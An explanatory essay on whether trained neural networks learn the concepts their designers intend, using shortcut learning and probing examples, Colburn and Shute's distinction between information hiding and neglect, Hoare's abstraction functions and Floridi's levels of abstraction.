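# Whether learned representations capture the abstractions designers intend

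## What the question asks

Engineers build a machine learning system by collecting examples of a task and running a procedure that adjusts a program until it does well on them. They usually want the program to use a particular concept. The makers of a ship detector, for example, want it to respond to ships and ignore the weather, the colour of the paint and the background. The intended abstraction is this concept or structure, together with what the system should ignore. But the procedure rewards only correct outputs, and a program can produce those on the examples without using the intended abstraction. Computer scientists and philosophers both write about whether a given system uses it and how anyone could tell.

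### Networks and training

Most current systems of this kind are artificial neural networks. A network consists of simple units, also known as neurons, in a sequence of layers. A photograph enters the first layer as a list of numbers giving the colour and brightness of each pixel. Every unit in the next layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant (the bias) and applies some simple function to the total. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, a primer for beginners, write the rule like this:

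aᵢ = ReLU(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + bᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the output of unit j in the earlier layer, wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit i, bᵢ is the bias, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit has two inputs, 0.9 and 0.2, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. The total is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the unit outputs 1.1. If the first input were 0.1, the total would be −0.5 and the unit would output 0.

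A network's activations are the numbers its units produce for one input, and researchers usually consider them one layer at a time. A layer with 512 units turns each photograph into a list of 512 activations. The final layer turns the activations below it into an answer, such as a score for "ship". Machine learning researchers often loosely call a pattern of activations a representation of the input if it carries information about the input. Part of the dispute is whether the pattern also stands for a concept, as the word "ship" stands for ships.

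A new network has arbitrary weights and gives useless answers. To train it, the designers collect photographs, label each one "ship" or "not ship", and choose an objective, a formula for how far the outputs are from the labels. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower this error, and moves all the weights a small step in the directions that would. After many such steps, the error is usually small.

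Designers choose the data, the labels, the objective and the general layout of a network, but not what a unit in the middle of it responds to. Somebody writing a ship detector by hand would have to define a hull in code, whereas a trained network's code contains no such definition. As Donner and colleagues put it, networks find patterns that people later perceive as features, "without being told in advance what to look for". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares training a network to growing a plant. He writes that a gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis but does not determine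 the plant's exact shape.

### Ships and water

In a hypothetical case, a team trains a network on 500 photographs of ships and 500 of other things. People mostly photograph ships afloat, so water appears in 95% of the ship photographs and only 5% of the others.

| | Water in view | No water in view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ships | 475 | 25 |
| Other things | 25 | 475 |

The rule "water means ship" is right about the 475 ships with water and the 475 other things without it, so it scores 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. It would score about the same on new photographs from the same source, which engineers normally use to check a trained network. But if the test consisted entirely of ships in dry dock, with no water in view, and stretches of empty sea, the rule would get every photograph wrong. It would still track water as accurately as before, and reversing its answers would give a score of 100%.

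Water is a proxy here, meaning a feature that correlates with the intended concept in the training data and that a network can use instead. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule that relies on a proxy a shortcut. Such a rule does well on data like the training data and fails on data that differ from them systematically.

Training that keeps lowering the error sometimes takes a network from the water rule to the real concept of a ship, which would score 100% in training. But a network can also reach zero training error by keeping the water rule and memorising the 50 exceptions, which need not help with the dry dock. Fresh photographs from the same source would reveal this, because their exceptions would be new. If water had been in all 500 ship photographs and in none of the others, however, the water rule and the ship rule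 would agree on every photograph the team had, and neither the training error nor fresh photographs from the same source could be used to tell them apart.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper's examples, which range from medical imaging to genomics, show that such predictors can behave very differently when people use them in other settings.

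Something close to the ship case has happened. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on a standard collection of photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used an older technique that summarises small patches of the image. Their average precision on boats was similar, at 77% and 71%, but maps of which pixels counted towards each decision showed that the neural network relied on the boat's silhouette and the older classifier on water at the bottom of the picture. The older classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while for the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat". It is therefore worth checking whether a trained system relies on a proxy, though it may well have avoided one. Researchers also deliberately build datasets in which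 a proxy is available. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds described in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026), about 95% of the training images in each class have the matching background.

### What it could mean to have the concept

When somebody reports that a network has the concept of a ship, the report could amount to any of these claims:

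- An observer can decode the concept from the activations. Given only the numbers in some layer, the observer can tell whether the photograph shows a ship.
- The network uses that information to produce its output.
- What the network uses applies to the same cases as the intended concept, including cases unlike the training data.

A very small network is enough to show the difference between them. The layer just before its output has two units. Unit H is 1 when the photograph contains a hull and 0 otherwise, and unit W does the same for water. The output score is p·H + q·W, where training sets the weights p and q, and the network outputs "ship" when the score is above 0.5.

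Suppose training ends with p = 0 and q = 1. H still indicates whether there is a ship in the picture, in dry dock or anywhere else, so the concept is decodable. The usual tool for this is a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from activations, and a probe on this layer could be 100% accurate. But changing H from 1 to 0 doesn't change the network's score. The network relies on water, so it still gets 0% on the dry docks and empty seas.

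A network can compute where the hulls are without using that information in its output. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports image classifiers that scored 0% on their worst group of images, even though a simple decoder could recover the relevant feature from their activations. On Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer greatly improved results on the worst group. In the small ship network, that corresponds to changing p and q while leaving H and W fixed.

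Decoding results also depend on which photographs the observer uses. If the layer had no unit H, a probe using only W would still predict "ship" correctly for 95% of the original photographs, and a careless reader might conclude that the network represents ships fairly well. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* about the popular idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. They argue that such a claim is well defined only relative to a particular model, a location in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset.

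Now suppose training ends with p = 1 and q = 0. The answer depends on H, and the network passes the test with the dry docks and the empty sea. But a human observer decided that H stood for hulls. Suppose H actually responds to a long, low body with something tall standing on it. All 500 ships in the training photographs had a mast or a funnel, and nothing in the other 500 photographs had that shape. On those 1,000 photographs, H is then a perfect indicator of ships, and forcing it from 1 to 0 turns "ship" into "not ship", so the information is both decodable and in use. Yet the network answers "not ship" for a flat barge and "ship" for a factory with a chimney. The unit's pattern and the intended concept apply to different cases, and the test that exposed the water rule does not reveal this mismatch.

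In the statistical sense, H in that example carries information about both ships and tall things on long, low things, since it correlates with both. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that a correlation by itself does not settle what a state represents. Their paper *Use and usability*, a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts existing uses of the word "representation" into three levels. At the most permissive level, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. A stricter usage requires that the information bear on the system's goals or come in a format that later stages could easily read. The strictest requires that the system actually use the information. On their account, decoding with a simple model can show that information is available in a convenient format, but not that anything uses it.

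Others include use in the definition. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) holds that part of a model represents a concept only if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if taking it out or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. By that standard, H does not represent ships in the network that relies on water. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a similar proposal by Harding, who also requires that a representation be able to misrepresent. That requirement is hard to apply because an empty sea sets W to 1, which is a mistake if W stands for ships but correct if W stands for water.

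Use also comes in degrees. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a component has an effect from showing what its function is. If a unit adjusted the contrast of every photograph, disabling it might well make the ship detector less accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude that the unit represented ships.

Whether a network's feature applies to the same cases as the intended concept depends on what the designers intended, and they may not have settled that themselves. They may not have decided, for example, whether a hovercraft or a model in a bottle counts as a ship. A specification, meaning a statement of what a system must do, would settle such cases, but designers often use machine learning because they cannot write one. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging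 and, for complex problems, is mostly impossible to formalise. Still, people who disagree about hovercraft can agree that a ship in dry dock is a ship and that an empty sea contains none, which is enough to show that a network is wrong when it misclassifies those cases. A feature can also match a concept to a greater or lesser degree. In Freiesleben's example, a child who can add positive numbers but makes mistakes with negative ones has learned addition to some extent.

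If a network relies on a proxy, its performance on familiar inputs is a poor guide to what it will do on inputs where the proxy and the intended concept differ. Someone who labelled a unit "ship" because it was active for ships in the training photographs may later trust that label when the unit is active for a photograph of a factory.

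## Colburn and Shute on hiding and neglecting information

An intended abstraction includes what a system should ignore, and a person can ignore a detail in two senses. In *Abstraction in Computer Science* (2007), the computer scientists Timothy Colburn and Gary Shute distinguish information neglect, where a detail is left out altogether, from information hiding, where it still functions at a lower level but people working at the level above don't see it. Somebody proving a theorem about triangles neglects their colour, which plays no part in the proof. A car's fuel injection is hidden from the driver, but the car would stop without it. Colburn and Shute argue that mathematicians abstract by neglecting information and computer scientists by hiding it. They had handwritten software in mind and did not discuss trained networks.

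### The tradition they start from

Colburn and Shute begin with John Locke, who wondered how people acquire a general word like "water" when they encounter only particular instances of water, such as Lake Superior or a dripping tap. He answered that the word stands for an abstract idea, which people form by leaving out the time and place of each instance.

The philosopher David Lewis approached abstraction from logic. On his analysis, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would fall over" is true if kangaroos fall over in every possible world that is sufficiently like ours but has tailless kangaroos. This raises the question of whether such worlds are concrete or abstract, and Lewis found that the usual tests conflict. For example, abstract things supposedly have no location and sets are supposedly abstract, yet a set of located things seems to have a location, if a scattered one. Lewis preferred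 to look at how people get from a concrete thing to an abstract one. They subtract specificity until an incomplete description of the concrete thing is a complete description of the abstraction. A floor plan leaves out most of what is true of a house, but it can describe the layout completely. Lewis added that people who do this are ignoring some features of the original thing, not creating a new thing that lacks them.

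Set theorists have a similar principle, which lets them take any set and any property and form the set of members that have that property. Someone who forms the set of red ships from the set of all ships can ignore the ships' tonnage.

The last account Colburn and Shute cite is by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who call a deductive system "doubly abstract" because it disregards the specific qualities of its subject matter and also selects some relations and neglects others. Colburn (1999), in *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology*, describes how Cohen and Nagel demonstrated this by taking a set of axioms for plane geometry, replacing every mention of points, lines and planes with bare symbols, and still proving theorems. In all these accounts, abstracting means ignoring features. Colburn and Shute accept this for mathematics but deny that it describes what programmers do.

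### Inference structures and interaction patterns

Their argument starts from what the two disciplines produce. Mathematicians produce theorems and proofs, which fit together into what Colburn and Shute call inference structures, and their main example is group theory. A group is a set of elements with an operation, written \*, that combines any two elements into a third. It has to satisfy three axioms:

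- Grouping makes no difference: (a \* b) \* c = a \* (b \* c).
- Some element e is an identity, so that e \* a = a \* e = a for every a.
- Every element has an inverse, with which it combines to give e.

The integers form a group under addition, with 0 as the identity and −5 as the inverse of 5. The quarter turns of a square also form a group, with no turn as the identity.

Suppose a group had two identities, e and f. Then e \* f = f, because e is an identity, and e \* f = e, because f is one. So e = f, and a group has only one identity. The proof leaves out whether the elements are numbers or turns. Because of this information neglect, it applies to both, and to any other collection that satisfies the axioms.

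The central activity of computer science is producing software, which Colburn and Shute think of as patterns of interaction. At a basic level, a program's instructions interact with data in memory. At other levels, subroutines interact with one another, or a whole system interacts with its users. They stress that users are unpredictable and that a programmer can't abstract them away to simplify the problem. They also cite the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued that a formal proof can at best guarantee that an algorithm is correct, not that a physical machine running it will work correctly.

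The two disciplines also differ in their notation. Mathematicians use a few stable tools, mostly sets and logic. Programmers began with registers and memory addresses, moved on to variables and subroutines, and now work with objects and threads, because faster and smaller machines repeatedly allowed them to add new layers on top of the old ones.

### Essential at one level and inessential at the next

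Colburn and Shute define information hiding by its treatment of details that are essential in "a lower-level processing context" but inessential to somebody designing or writing software. An example in Colburn's 1999 paper shows how one detail can be both. A programmer writes

c = a + b

and a compiler, a program that translates code into more machine-like code, turns this line into three instructions. The processor is to copy a into a register (a small store inside the processor), add b to that register, and copy the result to c. Another program then translates each instruction into a string of 32 zeros and ones.

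The programmer has no reason to care which register holds the sum. But the processor needs a specific register to do the addition, and if another instruction overwrote it halfway through, c would be wrong. The programmer can ignore the choice only because somebody has built a compiler that makes it. Geometry requires no such choice, because a theorem about a triangle holds whatever the triangle's colour.

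The tables taught in introductory programming courses work on the same principle. A table is an abstract data type, which is a kind of data together with the operations that programs can perform on it. Colburn and Shute trace the pattern to telephone books and dictionaries, in which people use a key, such as a name, to find other information, such as a number. A program can add an entry to a table or look one up. The programmer who builds the table might store the entries in order of arrival or keep them sorted, and a program that looks up a name gets the same number either way. But the entries must be stored in some arrangement, or there would be nothing to look up.

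Their most detailed example is the internet, which engineers organise in five layers. When someone requests a web page, software in the application layer composes the request according to the rules for web pages. The transport layer breaks messages into small blocks, the network layer chooses a route for them, the data link layer carries them across each link, and the physical layer encodes the bits as signals in a wire, a fibre or the air. On the way down, every layer below the application layer adds a header to the data, and the matching layer at the other end removes it. A header might contain a block's place in the sequence, so that if blocks 1, 2 and 3 arrive in the order 2, 1, 3, the receiving transport layer can put them back in order. The browser never receives the headers, although the page might have been scrambled without them. Engineers have introduced much faster physical links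 over the years without having to change the layers above.

The Observer pattern, a standard software design technique, applies the idea inside a single program. Suppose a shop wants all its displays to change as soon as its stock does. A programmer could write instructions for each display into the inventory code, but would then have to revise that code whenever the shop bought a new kind of display. Under Observer, each display joins a list and provides an operation with an agreed name, such as "update". When the stock changes, the inventory code calls "update" for every display on the list. Each display's own code determines what happens next, such as redrawing a number or flashing a light.

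### Parnas and the anticipation of change

Colburn and Shute present information hiding as a term that computer scientists already use, but they don't cite its source, a 1972 paper by the software engineer David Parnas. *Information hiding*, a set of course notes from the University of Washington, calls the technique "perhaps the most important intellectual tool" for supporting software design. Parnas argued that designers should divide a program into modules mainly according to what they expect to change. If they expect to change how the program stores its data, for example, they should confine the storage method to one module and let the rest of the program reach the data only through fixed operations. According to the same notes, this idea motivated abstract data types, such as the table, and is a key idea in object-oriented programming, to which Observer belongs.

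Colburn and Shute give much the same reason for hiding information. If a programmer rewrites the inside of a procedure but keeps its interface, the code that calls it needs no revision. In *Decoupling as a Fundamental Value of Computer Science* (2011), they go further and hold that a fundamental value of the discipline is to keep dependencies between parts of a program from becoming couplings, because coupling inhibits change. The link between hiding and complexity seems to hold historically. In *The minimal levels of abstraction in the history of modern computing*, Gobbo and Benini (2014) find that as computer systems grew more complex, their makers hid more and more information.

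Parnas's reasoning also explains why neglect would not work for a software designer. A component that somebody may want to replace has to exist somewhere, preferably in only one place.

### Software as a "concrete abstraction"

Colburn had drawn an earlier version of the contrast in 1999, while writing about a legal puzzle. The US State Department had stopped an author from exporting a book on cryptography because it came with a floppy disk of encryption programs. Without the disk, the book could have been exported freely, even though the same programs were printed in it. The programs counted as speech in print but as part of a dangerous machine on disk. Some writers on software copyright had concluded that software is a machine that happens to be made of text.

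Colburn thinks this conflates software's medium of description, which is text in a formal language, with its medium of execution, which is circuits and semiconductors. He calls software a "concrete abstraction", a phrase taken from a textbook title, because the program encoded in a computer's memory is concrete and its description is abstract.

He also says that mathematicians eliminate content, as Cohen and Nagel did with points and lines, while programmers enlarge it. His example is a piece of code that reads two matrices (grids of numbers) and multiplies them. It takes eleven lines of nested loops whose purpose is hard to make out. If the programmer moves the loops into named procedures, the main program shrinks to three lines, two calls to "ReadMatrix" and one to "MultiplyMatrices". The order in which the matrices fill up then appears only in the definitions of the procedures. By repeating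 this step, programmers can write about customers, recipes or flight plans, for which the machine has no instructions. Colburn did not yet use the term information hiding, but the matrix example fits it.

Colburn then asks how the abstract description relates to the concrete process. He works through the theories philosophers have proposed for mind and body, and rules out any causal link, arguing that a formal system can't move electrons. He settles on a version of pre-established harmony, the old theory that God set mind and body to run in step, like two synchronized clocks. For software, he puts the programmer in God's place. Program text and electrical events correspond because people spent years designing processors and compilers to make them correspond, and nobody has done that work for the middle layers of a trained network.

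Irmak, in *Software is an Abstract Artifact*, objects to the phrase "concrete abstraction". If concrete things are in space and time and abstract things are not, anything that is essentially both has contradictory properties. Irmak argues that software is abstract but, unlike a Platonic form, begins to exist when people create it. Breaking a Windows 7 disc destroys a copy, but Windows 7 still exists. Software also can't be identical with its text, since Firefox has different code on Windows and on a Mac, or with its algorithm, which changes with every update. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, a piece of software would on this view cease to exist only once every copy was gone, its authors were dead and nobody else remembered the algorithms.

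Colburn's 1999 paper provides the basis for a reply, because it treats the encoded program as concrete and the description as abstract, and two things can correspond in this way without contradiction. But then no single thing is both concrete and abstract, so Irmak seems to be right that the phrase misleads. The distinction between hiding and neglect holds either way, since it depends only on whether the omitted details still exist at some lower level.

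### Laws that programmers make

In *Abstraction, law, and freedom in computer science* (2010), Colburn and Shute ask whether computing has laws, as physics does. They suggest invariants, which are conditions that a programmer commits to keeping true while a program runs. For example, if a program adds up the list 4, 7, 2 one entry at a time, its running total goes from 0 to 4, 11 and 13. The invariant is that the running total always equals the sum of the entries added so far. If this is still true after the last entry, the program's answer is correct.

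They work through a larger example in a companion essay, *Knowledge, Truth, and Values in Computer Science*. A binary search tree is one way to build a table. Each key sits at a node with up to two branches below it, and the invariant is that all keys down the left branch are smaller than the node's key and all keys down the right branch are larger. To find a key, the program starts at the top and goes left or right at each node. If 10 is at the top and a careless programmer's code puts 12 on the left, a search for 12 will go right and miss it.

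Colburn and Shute call the laws of computing prescriptive and those of natural science descriptive, because a programmer can easily break an invariant, while a planet can't break the law of gravitation. They also think suspending a law can be a creative act. A binary search tree can satisfy its invariant and still be nearly useless. In a well-balanced tree of a million keys, a program needs about 20 steps to reach the bottom, because each step roughly halves the number of keys left to search. But if the keys arrived in ascending order, each new one went to the right of the last, so the tree is a single chain a million nodes long.

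Red-black trees solve this with extra rules. The programmer colours every node red or black, requires the same number of black nodes on every path from top to bottom, and forbids a red node from having a red parent. No path can then be more than twice as long as in a perfectly balanced tree, so a million keys need at most about 40 steps. A new key sometimes breaks one of the rules whichever colour it gets, but researchers found ways to rearrange and recolour the tree so that it follows them again.

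The 2010 paper also compares programmers' abstractions with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's levels of abstraction, which describe a system in terms of chosen observable features. Fan (2020) wrote the published reply to Colburn and Shute on this subject, in *Laws in Philosophy of Info-Computationalism*. Fan accepts their account of computing but disputes the contrast with nature, arguing that laws of nature are also human-made, metaphorical and prescriptive. Even if that is so, people respond differently to a violated invariant than to an apparent violation of a law of nature. When a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers revise the theory or look for an unseen body, whereas a programmer who finds 12 on the wrong side of 10 corrects the tree.

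### How well the contrast holds

Colburn and Shute write that there is "no clear-cut boundary" between mathematics and computer science, because each discipline can take the other as its subject. They only want to describe the direction in which the two differ, and a few counterexamples would not refute that. But their conclusion makes a stronger claim, that in computer science information "cannot be neglected, but must be hidden".

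Mathematicians hide information too. In *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, Commelin and Topaz (2023) draw on leading the liquid tensor experiment, in which about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists used the program Lean to check an intricate proof by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. Scholze had been unable to keep all the objects in the proof in mind at once. Commelin and Topaz credit much of the project's success to abstraction boundaries, which separate how a concept behaves from how it is constructed. They compare the definition of a group to header files in the programming language C, which list what a piece of code offers without showing how it works. Mathematicians also apply famous theorems as black boxes, without following the proofs. Lean enforces this habit, because once it has checked a proof, later proofs cannot use anything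 constructed inside it.

The theorem would still have no support without its proof. The proof is essential at one level and inessential at the next, which is how Colburn and Shute describe hiding. Hiding it has the same benefit as hiding information in software. *QED at Large*, a 2020 survey of formally verified software, describes people who write interfaces for collections of lemmas so that they can change the proofs without breaking dependent theorems.

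To show how uniform mathematical notation is, Colburn and Shute mention that Whitehead and Russell built the integers from pairs of counting numbers, the fractions from pairs of integers, and the real numbers from sets of fractions. Adding 1 to √2 is defined in this construction in terms of sets of fractions, though someone doing the addition doesn't usually think about them.

Even the group, their model of neglecting information, can also be read as hiding it. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, whose views *Chasing Individuation* (2016) discusses, took abstract groups as a prime example of abstraction by deletion, in which one omits part of the data. Group theory on its own does omit that data, but a mathematician who applies one of its theorems to the integers can still use everything else that is true of them.

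The Java Virtual Machine raises the same issue from the side of computing. It is a specification of an imaginary computer. Programmers translate a Java program once into instructions for this imaginary computer, and the program then runs on any real computer that has software to imitate it. Colburn and Shute call this a "quintessential example" of information hiding. Yet they also write that the specification "by necessity ignores" how each kind of hardware carries out the operations, and ignoring is what they said mathematicians do. The specification on its own neglects the hardware. The details exist at a lower level, and are hidden, only when someone adds the imitating software for a particular chip.

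So the distinction seems to be between a description by itself and a description with a lower level that implements it. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a similar interpretation of the 2007 paper, in which computational abstraction hides information without destroying it, and a detail ignored at one level must be handled at a lower one. For example, programmers don't have to think about where a variable is stored in memory, but the virtual machine has to allocate the memory. Since software has to run, computer scientists nearly always need that lower level, while mathematicians can often do without it. This supports the tendency that Colburn and Shute describe, but not the claim that computing can't neglect information.

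In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi recommends the 2007 paper and offers his own as a possible sequel. He says the idea is the same, but he prefers the term "information selecting" because a system's designer chooses what should be observable. His wording makes it clearer that somebody has to make the choice, which is easy to forget when a tool has hidden the same details for decades.

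Programs also destroy information. Chung, Hayatpur and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Critical Abstraction for Software*, discuss David Elliott's artwork *Generation Loss*, for which a digital photograph was saved 600 times with compression. Each save discarded a little detail, and the last image is a field of colour. No lower level of the final file contains the original picture. Colburn and Shute have little reason to object to the general point, since they grant that every science, including computer science, builds models that eliminate inessential details.

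Hiding can also fail. Chung and colleagues cite the "Law of Leaky Abstractions", the programmer Joel Spolsky's name for the observation that non-trivial abstractions often expose the workings they were meant to hide. For example, two tables of a million entries can offer the same operations and return the same answers, but if one is stored as a balanced search tree and the other as a single chain, the slowest search takes about 20 steps in the first and a million in the second. A programmer whose application has stalled will have to find out how the table is built. Colburn and Shute touch on this only in passing, when they remark that changes to the physical layer of the internet don't affect the layers above except by making them faster. *Comparing the costs of abstraction for DL frameworks*, a 2020 paper on software for building neural networks, adopts their definition of abstraction in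 order to examine how to measure its drawbacks.

An abstraction can leak only if there is something underneath it, so a leak is a fair sign that a detail was hidden rather than neglected. A triangle's colour, for example, is neglected in geometry and doesn't interfere with proofs. But leaks don't separate computer science from mathematics either. Commelin and Topaz describe how mathematicians commonly cite the proof of a lemma instead of its statement, because the proof happens to establish something stronger. Readers then have to go through the proof to check what it shows.

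Hidden and neglected details can look the same to someone who sees only the operations an abstraction offers. Suppose two museums each keep a set of visitors' names that can only be used to check whether a given person has ever come. The first museum's program stores a new record at every visit and searches through them all, while the second's discards any name it already has. Both give the same answers, but only the first museum could still work out how often somebody came. To tell the programs apart, an engineer would have to inspect what they store or notice that the first gets slower as regular visitors keep coming back.

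## When a program correctly implements an abstraction

The first museum's program may store a regular visitor's name forty times, while the set of visitors its staff have in mind contains each person only once. The program still correctly records who has visited. For software that people write, computer scientists can state exactly what this kind of correctness requires and can often prove that a program has it.

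### Hoare's abstraction function

The usual method goes back to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who published it in *Proof of correctness of data representations* (1972). It relies on an abstraction function, a rule that gives the abstract value that each concrete state of a program stands for. Suppose a programmer wants to work with sets of numbers but stores them as lists. The abstraction function, α, takes each list to the set of numbers that occur in it:

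α([3, 1, 3]) = {1, 3}

The lists [1, 3] and [3, 1] stand for the same set, because a set has no order and no repeats.

Now suppose the program adds 2 by putting it at the end of the list. The new list is [3, 1, 3, 2], which stands for {1, 2, 3}. Someone who thinks only about sets would start from {1, 3}, add 2 and also get {1, 2, 3}. The adding procedure is correct if the two routes agree for every number x and every list L:

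α(L with x added at the end) = α(L) with x added to the set

In other words, operating and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then operating. Two other procedures that a programmer might write for the same list fail this condition:

| Operation on [3, 1, 3] | Operate, then abstract | Abstract, then operate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 2 at the end | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
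| Remove the first 3 in the list | {1, 3} | {1} |
| Report the length of the list as the size of the set | 3 | 2 |

A size is an ordinary number that stands for itself, so 3 is simply the wrong answer.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) use a similar bug as an exercise. A program inserts the letter a twice, deletes it once and then still finds it in the set. The mistake may be in the insertion procedure, for storing a second copy, or in the procedures for deleting and reporting the size, for not allowing for duplicates. The programmer decides which by choosing an invariant for the list. If the invariant forbids duplicates, the insertion procedure has to check for an existing copy first. The list [3, 1, 3] then can't occur, and the other two procedures are correct as they stand.

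The invariant restricts which lists can occur, but it doesn't determine what they mean. Another set of slides from the University of Washington has an insertion procedure that encrypts each letter before storing it. The list still contains no duplicates, but if the cipher turns a into q, inserting a produces a list that stands for {q}. But if every other procedure also encrypts letters, so that a search for a looks for q, users always get the right answer. The program is then correct under a different abstraction function that decrypts the letters first, and an engineer who read the stored letters as unencrypted would misunderstand the list.

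In *Functional Semantics of Modules*, Gannon, Hamlet and Mills (1984) proved that it is enough to check one operation at a time. A module here is a part of a program that stores some kind of data and offers operations on it. They call a module correct if every sequence of operations that begins and ends with ordinary values gives the same result as the abstract operations would. They find it strange that this definition doesn't mention the abstraction function. By their theorem, a module is correct if a single abstraction function satisfies the condition for every operation and leaves ordinary values unchanged. If the first operation leaves a list that stands for the right set, the second starts from a list that stands for the right set, and so on until the program reports an answer.

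Their worked example is fractions. A program stores a fraction as a pair of whole numbers, the second of which can't be 0, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) both stand for one half. To cube a fraction, the program cubes both numbers. It turns (2, 4) into (8, 64), which stands for one eighth, the cube of one half. The general proof uses only the fact that (n/d)³ = n³/d³, and it covers every pair, including untested ones.

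Tennent writes in *Correctness of Data Representations in Algol-like Languages* that Hoare described the validity of the method as "a fairly obvious theorem". But nobody had been able to prove it rigorously for realistic programming languages, because there was no satisfactory mathematical account of local variables in languages where procedures can take other procedures as inputs. Tennent offered a new model of one such family of languages to fill this gap.

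### Levels of abstraction

A programmer who writes down an abstraction function has already decided what to describe at each level. Floridi's *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* gives general definitions for such decisions. A typed variable is a name together with the set of values it can take. It becomes an observable once somebody states which feature of a system it represents. Two researchers might both use a variable h for people's height, with the same possible values, but if one means feet and the other metres, they have different observables. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

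The right level of abstraction depends on the purpose. Someone tasting a wine needs observables such as colour, acidity and length, while a buyer needs the maker, vintage and price. A badly chosen level can make an orderly system look chaotic. Floridi imagines someone watching a chess game who sees only which column each piece is in. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen at random. Combining this view with one that shows only the rows recovers the whole game.

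Floridi also defines a system's behaviour at a level of abstraction as the combinations of values of its observables that can actually occur. For example, four observables might record the colours of the four traffic lights at a junction. Their types allow all four lights to be green at once, but the behaviour of a working junction excludes that combination.

Floridi calls a set of levels and the relations between them a gradient of abstraction. In a nested gradient, each level describes the system in more detail than the one above. One level might describe a traffic light by its colour (red, amber or green), and a more detailed level by its wavelength. A function maps each wavelength the light can emit to a colour, much as Hoare's abstraction function maps each list to a set, and every colour must have at least one wavelength. The behaviour at the detailed level must also be consistent with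 the behaviour at the level above. If the description in colours rules out four green lights, the description in wavelengths can't allow four wavelengths from the green band.

Floridi's definitions require people to be explicit about what they are describing, but they don't specify what should happen when a description doesn't match the system. If a fault turns all four lights green, a description that rules this out is inaccurate, but engineers will repair the lights and keep the description.

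### Specifications and intentions

The engineers treat their description as a specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher of computing Raymond Turner, who says that something is a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". Turner adds that the same sentences could instead serve as a model, but people would then revise them if they didn't match the system. *Computational Intention* gives the example of a program for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Treating the mathematical definition as the program's specification is an intentional act. A formal proof can then settle the separate question of whether the program's outputs agree with the definition.

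Correctness can fail in more than one place, because a computing system has more than two levels. Giuseppe Primiero, another philosopher of computing, distinguishes six. The encyclopedia's example is a smartphone app that blocks calls from call centres:

| Level | In the app |
| --- | --- |
| Intention | Customers want to stop annoying calls from call centres |
| Specification | Keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it regularly, and block any call from a number on it |
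| Algorithm | A procedure for checking whether a number is on the list |
| High-level program | The procedure in a language such as Java |
| Machine code | Instructions that the phone's processor can carry out |
| Execution | The physical process in the phone |

Turner holds that each level sets the standard for the one below. For example, a stack is an abstract store from which a program can take only the item it added last. Programmers often build one out of an array, which is a row of numbered slots. If the program takes out the wrong item, the fault is in the array code, not in the definition of a stack.

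Alan Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an error of functioning, a machine fails to carry out its program, perhaps because a component has broken. In an error of conclusion, the machine follows its program but still fails at its task. Suppose a hospital rings its patients through a call centre, and a call-blocking app blocks the calls. The app may correctly implement its specification at every level, but the specification did not describe what the app's customers wanted.

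The levels also require different kinds of checking. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but they have to test a physical machine, and tests can reveal faults but never show that none remain. To verify that a specification matches the customers' intentions, they would need access to the customers' minds. The makers of a ship detector can check that it labels all 1,000 training photographs correctly, but they wanted a detector that also recognizes ships in dry dock.

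The causal theory of function, which the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed, leaves out intentions. On this theory, an object's function depends on its physical capacities, as the heart's function of pumping blood depends on its ability to contract. But if the app began blocking the owner's friends, the theory would imply that the app had gained a new function, when it had obviously malfunctioned. The theory also can't distinguish a phone's function from side effects, such as warming up during a long call. The intentional theory avoids both problems by letting designers or users determine the function, but it leaves unclear how a mental state in one person gives a function to a physical object somewhere else. Turner wants to combine the theories, since a function needs both a mechanism that performs it and people who want it performed.

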